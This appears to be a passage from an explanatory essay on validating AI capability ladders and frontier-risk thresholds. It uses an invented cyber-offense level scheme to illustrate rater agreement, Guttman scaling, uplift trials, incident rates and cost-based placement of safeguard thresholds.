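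Models' performance varies across domains, even on standard benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable led 167 to 164 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 206 tasks in 11 domains, where GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

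A strong common factor is compatible with such unevenness. Suppose one factor explains 75% of the variance in scores on a benchmark, and the standard deviation across models is 20 points. The remaining 25% has a standard deviation half as large, or 10 points. The difference in scores between two models with the same general ability would then have a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. If these differences follow a bell curve, almost half of such pairs would be at least 10 points apart. Epoch's index can therefore be a good guide to which of two models is better when their general abilities are far apart, but a poor guide to which of the top two models to use for a particular job.

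Uneven performance is a bigger problem for a ladder of levels than for an average. A model's strengths can offset its weaknesses in an average, but a level is supposed to guarantee a minimum on most tasks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Fable 5.2 as general and often expert, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

### Defining AGI by human cognitive abilities

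*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skills. It uses adapted human tests to score models in ten equally weighted areas, including knowledge, reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both are now well behind the best models. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so the separate scores show a gap that a single level would hide.

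The total still depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a range of averages, some of which penalize weak areas heavily. For scores of 100 and 25, for example, the ordinary average is 62.5 but the harmonic mean is 40. On this measure, GPT-5's total falls to about 24%. The two totals reflect different views about how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, and neither is wrong.

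The ten areas come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, which has a general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. The model has much stronger support in humans than Maslow's hierarchy ever had. The psychologist John Carroll reanalyzed more than 460 sets of test results before publishing his version in 1993, and nearly all major IQ tests have since adopted the model that combines his version with Cattell and Horn's. The choice of ten areas has weaker support. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard account lists 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, which hardly apply to software.

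*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the human evidence cannot show whether an adapted test measures the same property in a machine. A person who does well on a short reasoning test probably has a working memory and can remember last week, but GPT-5's scores show that a machine can excel in one area and have no ability in another. A model may also have seen similar questions in training. Morris and colleagues had already warned researchers to check whether human tests suit computers before using them as benchmarks.

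The factors found in machines so far don't clearly match the ten areas, though most of the benchmarks were not designed to measure those areas. Researchers could give the adapted tests to many models and see whether the scores group the same way people's do.

### The adoption questions for the ladders

People used all four scales before anyone had tested whether the levels formed an order. This matters least for the SAE levels, which are mainly a convention for describing how driving is divided between the human and the system.

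Some caveats disappeared in retelling. Morris and colleagues wanted to classify what systems can do rather than how they think, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* described their scheme as "six levels of intelligence". People also forgot a more practical caveat in the SAE levels, that a Level 2 driver must keep watching the road.

AI companies benefit from scales that present their products as steps toward a goal, and OpenAI planned to show its levels to investors. The company also assessed which level it had reached. Google DeepMind's researchers similarly rated their own company's systems, along with competitors'.

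Only the SAE levels are firmly established in government policy. Using the other scales is voluntary, whereas California requires large developers to describe their safety thresholds.

SAE responded to confusion by rewriting its definitions and redrawing its chart, but it kept the six levels. Google DeepMind's researchers have made a bigger change, moving from ranked levels toward a profile of separate abilities.

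## How an AI risk scheme could be validated

A developer that prefers ranked levels to separate scores can still test whether its levels work. Suppose a company sorts its AI models into four levels by how much they could help someone break into computer networks. The company and its figures are invented.

| Level | What a model must do to pass the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | Explain how a published security flaw works |
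| 2 | Write working code to attack a published flaw |
| 3 | Coach a simulated beginner through a break-in on a practice network |
| 4 | Break into a practice network with no human help |

The threshold is Level 3, which the company defines as the point where a model could significantly help a person with no security training break into a real business's network. Once a model reaches it, the company must monitor every use and check who its customers are. A panel of experts reads a file of each model's test results and decides whether the model has reached Level 3.

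### Writing down the claims

The company should write down what it claims, and what would count against each claim, before it collects any results, because otherwise it could explain away almost any result.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Experts can apply the threshold consistently. | Two panels with the same files often disagree. |
| The levels come in order. | Models often pass a higher test and fail a lower one. |
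| Level 3 models help beginners much more than Level 2 models do. | Beginners do about equally well with either. |
| The levels are more useful than a plain score. | The score predicts harm at least as well. |
| The scheme improves decisions. | Staff choose safeguards just as well without it. |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly advises people who publish AI benchmarks to state how readers should interpret a score, which population it covers, how testers must run the test and what decision the score is for. *The Benchmark Trap* summarizes a review of 445 benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which found that more than half had a disputed definition of what they measured, or none. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

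*Validity of Psychological Assessment*, by the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995), describes two ways a test can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. It can be too narrow, as it would be if all the company's practice networks ran the same software. It can also measure something irrelevant. For example, a model trained to refuse harmful requests might fail the coaching test even though a user who got around the refusals could still obtain the help. A model that had seen the solution during training might pass without having the skill.

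### Agreement between panels

The company gives the same 100 files to two panels that work separately.

| | Panel B: reached | Panel B: not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Panel A: reached | 10 | 10 |
| Panel A: not reached | 10 | 70 |

The panels agree on 80% of the files, but much of this could be luck. Each panel says "reached" 20% of the time. If they handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both say "reached" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of files and both say "not reached" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa, the statistic used in the DSM-5 field trials, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

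κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

The counts also show the practical problem. When one panel says a model has reached the threshold, the other agrees only half the time.

Kappa can be misleading when almost every case belongs in one category. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators recorded whether 57 medical trials had randomized individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomized individuals. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was only 0.04. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.88.

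For the company's files, AC1 would be 0.71, almost twice the kappa. The company should therefore choose its statistic in advance and publish all four counts. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* notes that kappa does not credit agreement that comes from the raters' expertise, and tends to understate agreement on rare categories. But the rare verdict is the one that triggers safeguards, and the panels agree on it only half the time, whichever formula is used. Including more files from models near the threshold would make the test more informative.

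Two studies from 2026 show how much a validation result depends on what the raters are asked to do. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, asked three senior engineering managers whether they recognized the parts of a risk framework, such as its failure scenarios, from their own work. They did in 90 of 94 ratings. All three agreed on whether they recognized the item in 28 of 32 cases, but they gave identical ratings to only 11 of 33 items. Iyer sensibly did not report a chance-corrected agreement figure, because such a figure means little when nearly all the ratings are near the top of the scale. Recognizing a scenario is evidence of face validity, but to test reliability, the managers would have had to sort real incidents into the framework's categories.

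Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, did have people sort real cases. They collected 547 failures reported by users of AI coding tools and developed a taxonomy of 33 types of risk. Two additional annotators practiced on 100 reports together, then independently coded sets of 30 and 39, reaching kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. These excellent figures suggest that people can learn the categories. However, they scored the annotators' answers against the lead author's, so the kappas show that the annotators had learned one person's reading of the taxonomy. The 69 reports also average only about two per type of risk. The company's panels should include people who did not help write the scheme, and the company should measure agreement before panel members discuss their answers.

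### Whether the levels form an order

Four pass-or-fail tests can produce 16 patterns of results. If the levels form a strict order, only five should occur: a model passes no tests, test 1, tests 1 and 2, tests 1 to 3, or all four. The social scientist Louis Guttman devised this way of checking an ordered scale, now known as Guttman scaling. An analyst counts the fewest results that would have to change for every model to fit one of the five patterns, then calculates

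reproducibility = 1 − (changes needed / total results)

By custom, 0.90 or more counts as a good fit. Suppose the company tests 40 models.

| Tests passed | Models | Changes needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 only | 2 | 1 |

Twelve of the 160 results would have to change to fit the order perfectly, so reproducibility is 0.925. This figure is high even though no model that passed test 3 or test 4 had passed all the tests below it, because on each test most models got the same result. Guessing the most common result for each test, without assuming any order, would produce only 20 errors and a score of 0.875. Assuming an order removes eight of those 20 errors, or 40%, which is less than the 60% minimum in a common rule of thumb.

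Such results would be easy to explain. A model might coach a beginner to use ready-made tools without being able to write attack code itself, and another might break into a network alone but explain its methods badly. If tests showed this pattern, the company should report the abilities separately. A few exceptions would not refute the order, since tests have errors. Mokken scaling, a probabilistic version of Guttman's method, allows for such exceptions.

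Developers also cannot assume that tasks that are harder for people are harder for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that exam questions people find hard are often trivial for models. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labeled 406 questions on Indian financial rules easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps each required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of 12 models. But in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), accuracy did fall as researchers added harder items, except on a test where models were already near the maximum.

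### Whether the levels are distinct groups

The company might also say that Level 3 models are a separate group, separated by a gap from the models below. It could test this with a taxometric method that needs three measures of the ability. An analyst ranks the models on one measure, cuts the ranking into slices, and calculates how far the other two measures rise and fall together (their covariance) within each slice.

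Suppose there are two groups, and the measures are unrelated within each group. In a slice where every model comes from the same group, the covariance is about zero. In a mixed slice, members of the upper group tend to score higher on both measures, which makes the measures rise and fall together. If p is the share of the slice that comes from the upper group, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the groups' average scores on the two measures, then

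covariance = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

If both differences are 40 points, the covariance is 144 in a slice with 10% of its models from the upper group, 400 in an evenly mixed slice, and 144 again at 90%. A peak in the middle therefore suggests two groups. If the ability is continuous, the covariance should stay roughly level.

This method usually needs several hundred cases, and no company has that many unrelated models. A peak could also reflect business decisions. If developers trained only small and very large models, scores would cluster in two groups even if ability rose smoothly with size. A threshold can be useful without a natural gap, so the company would do better not to claim one.

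### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the results. Human-centered evaluations like this are less common than technical ones. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 papers in which 83% measured technical performance and 30% included human-centered evaluation.

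To test the scheme, the company needs models from both sides of the threshold. It could give some beginners a Level 2 model, some a Level 3 model and some only the internet, and ask them all to break into a practice network. A trial with only the Level 3 model may show that the model is dangerous, but not that the threshold is in a sensible place.

The company must also decide in advance how much help counts as significant. Stelling and colleagues complained that Amazon's framework set a threshold at "material uplift" without saying how much uplift was material. A study led by Amazon staff, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), supplied a figure. It asked 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.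 Uplift counted as material if the model raised a rating by at least a tenth of the scale and the increase was statistically significant, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people revising one.

The model met this standard only for radiological attacks, but in all four areas it passed a separate test of whether its instruction reached expert level, with 19% to 69% of the rated material judged good enough. An evaluator who looked only at instruction quality would have flagged a risk in every area. The study still relied on experts' predictions, because nobody carried out the plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text without improving people's skill, a particular risk when judges rate written plans. The company can avoid this problem by recording whether beginners get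 into the practice network.

The result can also depend on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The Active Site laboratory trial, by contrast, found no clear difference in how many novices finished the core work.

Trials need a lot of people when success is rare. If 5% of beginners succeed alone and 10% succeed with the model, the company needs about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the model doubles success at an earlier step from 30% to 60%, about 40 per group are enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used earlier steps this way to analyze the Active Site trial. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and the estimated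 probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Earlier steps are good substitutes for final success only if people who reach them are more likely to finish.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, asks developers to state what their trial was large enough to detect. It also warns that people in the comparison group may use AI at home or come across it in search results. This would usually make the model appear less helpful than it is, and therefore safer.

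*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that regulators require a review when the uplift ratio exceeds a preset limit. The rule would have to account for uncertainty. In the Active Site trial, for example, the estimated ratio was 1.4, but the range went up to 2.62, so a limit of 2 would trigger a review if the regulator used the top of the range but not if it used the estimate. A regulator who wants to avoid missing a dangerous model should use the top of the range. Doing so would also give developers a reason to run larger trials.

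### Incidents, near misses and the rule of three

A safety threshold is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so the company has to test it against less serious events. Many people who try to break into a network will fail or do only minor damage, and the company can count these cases. It could record attempted attacks per million sessions, including near misses that its monitoring stopped. Al Hasan and Biswas graded 547 coding failures on a five-point scale, from trivial matters of style to immediate and irreversible harm, and rated 326 of them high or critical. They relied on users' reports, so they could not calculate how often such failures occur, but the company can calculate a rate from its own logs.

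If a risk scheme works, incident counts may not show whether its levels predict danger. Level 3 models with strict safeguards may cause fewer incidents than Level 2 models even though they are more dangerous. The company should therefore count all attempts at misuse, including those the safeguards block, and compare the models without safeguards in a sealed test network. It could also publish forecasts of how many attempts each level will attract and check them against the logs, much as the developers of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) do for software flaws. Near misses help predict catastrophes only if they have similar causes. For example, data on many clumsy attacks by teenagers would be of little use in predicting a skilled attack on a power grid.

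The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If each case has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through n independent cases without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When no catastrophe has occurred, the statistical rule of three approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate by dividing three by the number of releases. After 30 releases without a catastrophe, the rate could therefore still be about 10% per release (the exact limit is 9.5%). To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe. Releases are also rarely independent, since successive models share safeguards and may share an undiscovered flaw, so 30 releases may provide much less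 evidence than 30 independent cases.

### Comparison with a plain score

The company could replace its levels with a score from 0 to 100, where Level 3 would start at 70. If the help that beginners get rises steadily with the score, the levels discard useful information, as the Myers-Briggs letters do. If it jumps at 70, the boundary at Level 3 reflects a real difference.

The company can check whether the level adds information to the score by predicting how well beginners do with each model, first from the score alone and then from the score and level together. It should judge the predictions on models it did not use to work out the formula. If adding the level does not improve the predictions, the level is only shorthand for the score. The trials must use models without their safeguards, because safeguards that switch on at Level 3 could by themselves cause an abrupt change in beginners'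 results.

The comparison should also include model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that the main factor in a large set of benchmark results mostly reflected model size. A method that separated size from ability predicted results on new benchmarks better than one that did not. If the company's levels predict no better than size does, its tests have added little.

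Plain scores also have faults. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains that the units of many ability scales are arbitrary, because any transformation that keeps the models in the same order fits the data equally well. A rise from 60 to 70 may therefore not mean the same as a rise from 70 to 80. A single score can also hide that a model is strong in some areas and weak in others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead uses separate scales for broad abilities, branches of knowledge, and features that make a task harder, such as its length. The company could also compare its levels with a profile of this kind.

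### Whether decisions improve

Messick treated the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, so the company should also check how its staff use the levels. It could give some safety staff the files with levels attached and others the same files without them, then ask everyone which models need strict safeguards. Armstrong and Brodie ran a similar experiment with the BCG matrix and found that it made decisions worse.

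Suppose trials later show that ten of 100 models were dangerous. Strict safeguards cost $4 million per model and prevent 80% of the harm a dangerous model would cause. The table gives the total cost of safeguards and harm, in millions of dollars, for two estimates of the harm each dangerous model would cause without these safeguards.

| Policy | Models protected | Dangerous models missed | Cost if harm is $100 million | Cost if harm is $1 billion |
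|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect none | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Use the Level 3 threshold | 20 | 2 | 440 | 3,680 |
| Use a plain score with a low cut | 35 | 0 | 340 | 2,140 |
| Protect all | 100 | 0 | 600 | 2,400 |

With the lower estimate of harm, the threshold saves money compared with protecting every model. With the higher estimate, it is worse than protecting every model, because the two dangerous models it misses cost more than it saves. So a threshold can be better than having no safeguards but worse than applying them to every model. The plain score does best in both cases, but only because its cutoff is lower, and the company might do equally well by lowering the Level 3 threshold.

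### What a convention must still show

A company can reasonably say that its Level 3 threshold is a convention and doesn't need to mark a natural gap. But it must still show that panels can apply the threshold consistently, that models above it tend to give attackers more help than models below it, and that moving it would not produce clearly better decisions.

The best place for the line depends on costs. If p is the probability that a model is dangerous, safeguards pay for themselves when

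p > cost of safeguards / (harm × share of harm prevented)

With the lower estimate of harm, that is 4 / (100 × 0.8), or 5%, and with the higher one it is 0.5%. Better safeguards or a higher estimate of harm would therefore be good reasons to move the line, even if the models had not changed.

A convention that several companies share has the extra value of letting outsiders compare their models, but only if different companies would give the same model the same level. To check this, the companies could exchange files and classify each other's models.

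### Rules for revising or retiring the scheme

Cronbach and Meehl listed three explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the property, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. Suppose beginners do no better with a Level 3 model than with a Level 2 one. Coaching a simulated beginner may be too unlike coaching a person, beginners may fail for reasons that coaching cannot fix, or the trial may have given them too little time. Depending on the explanation, the company would need to change the test, the theory or the trial.

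A company that revises its test or its theory must collect fresh data. Cronbach and Meehl required this because a revision that fits the old results may fit only their peculiarities. A company that rewrites its definition until two panels agree on the same 100 files has not shown that they would agree on new files.

The company should decide in advance what will prompt a revision. For example, it might rewrite the definition of Level 3 if a second panel confirms fewer than 80% of "reached" verdicts, and report abilities separately if the levels fail the test of order. Whenever the company rewords a threshold, a panel should apply the old and new wordings to the same files, and the company should publish both sets of verdicts. Outsiders could then see whether the new wording had changed the verdict on any model. This has been hard to judge from Anthropic's revisions to its AI research threshold.

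Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to report clearly negative evidence as a "stop sign" until someone had reconciled the test with the theory or abandoned it. A safety threshold that fails validation needs an extra rule, because dangerous models could lose their protection if a company stopped using it. The company should keep the existing safeguards until it has something better. It should also retire tests that every model passes, since they no longer distinguish between models, and keep the raw results so that it can reclassify old models under a new scheme.

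### Acting before validation

Developers can object that validation is too slow. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says such studies are too expensive and slow to play more than a limited role in continuous risk assessment, especially when AI systems change quickly. It suggests using large, rigorous studies to develop cheaper tests that developers can repeat often. The company could run one large trial, find which quick tests best predict how well beginners perform, and use those tests on each new model until the next trial. The quick tests could become less accurate as models change, so the company would have to keep running large trials.

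Much of the work is also faster than the objection suggests. The company already has the files, so two panels could measure agreement within weeks, and an analyst could check the order of the levels in an afternoon. Even the Active Site trial took only eight weeks in the laboratory, plus months of planning and analysis. Amazon's researchers finished their trial before the model's release. They added safeguards where the model had exceeded the limits, and when they tested it again, it stayed within them.

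People disagree more about what to do before the evidence is in. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that until then, a test's users have no justification for basing final decisions on it, though it may suggest ideas for them to confirm by other means. Psychologists can often postpone a decision, but a company that waits for proof before adding safeguards has in effect decided to release the model without them. Messick was less strict, calling validity "a matter of degree, not all or none" in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990). When researchers cannot compare a test with the outcome it is supposed to predict, he allowed them to put more weight on other evidence, as long as they make a compelling argument that this evidence justifies using the test.

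The evidence the company needs should depend on what it wants to do. It can reasonably add monitoring because of an untested threshold, since the burden is limited and the decision can be reversed. It needs much stronger evidence to remove safeguards, or to tell the public that a model is safe because it falls below Level 3. Extra caution can also do harm. For example, customer checks could keep a useful model from the people who defend small businesses and hospitals, so the company should test even a precautionary threshold. It could set a deadline for the test and have an outside body decide what happens if it misses it.
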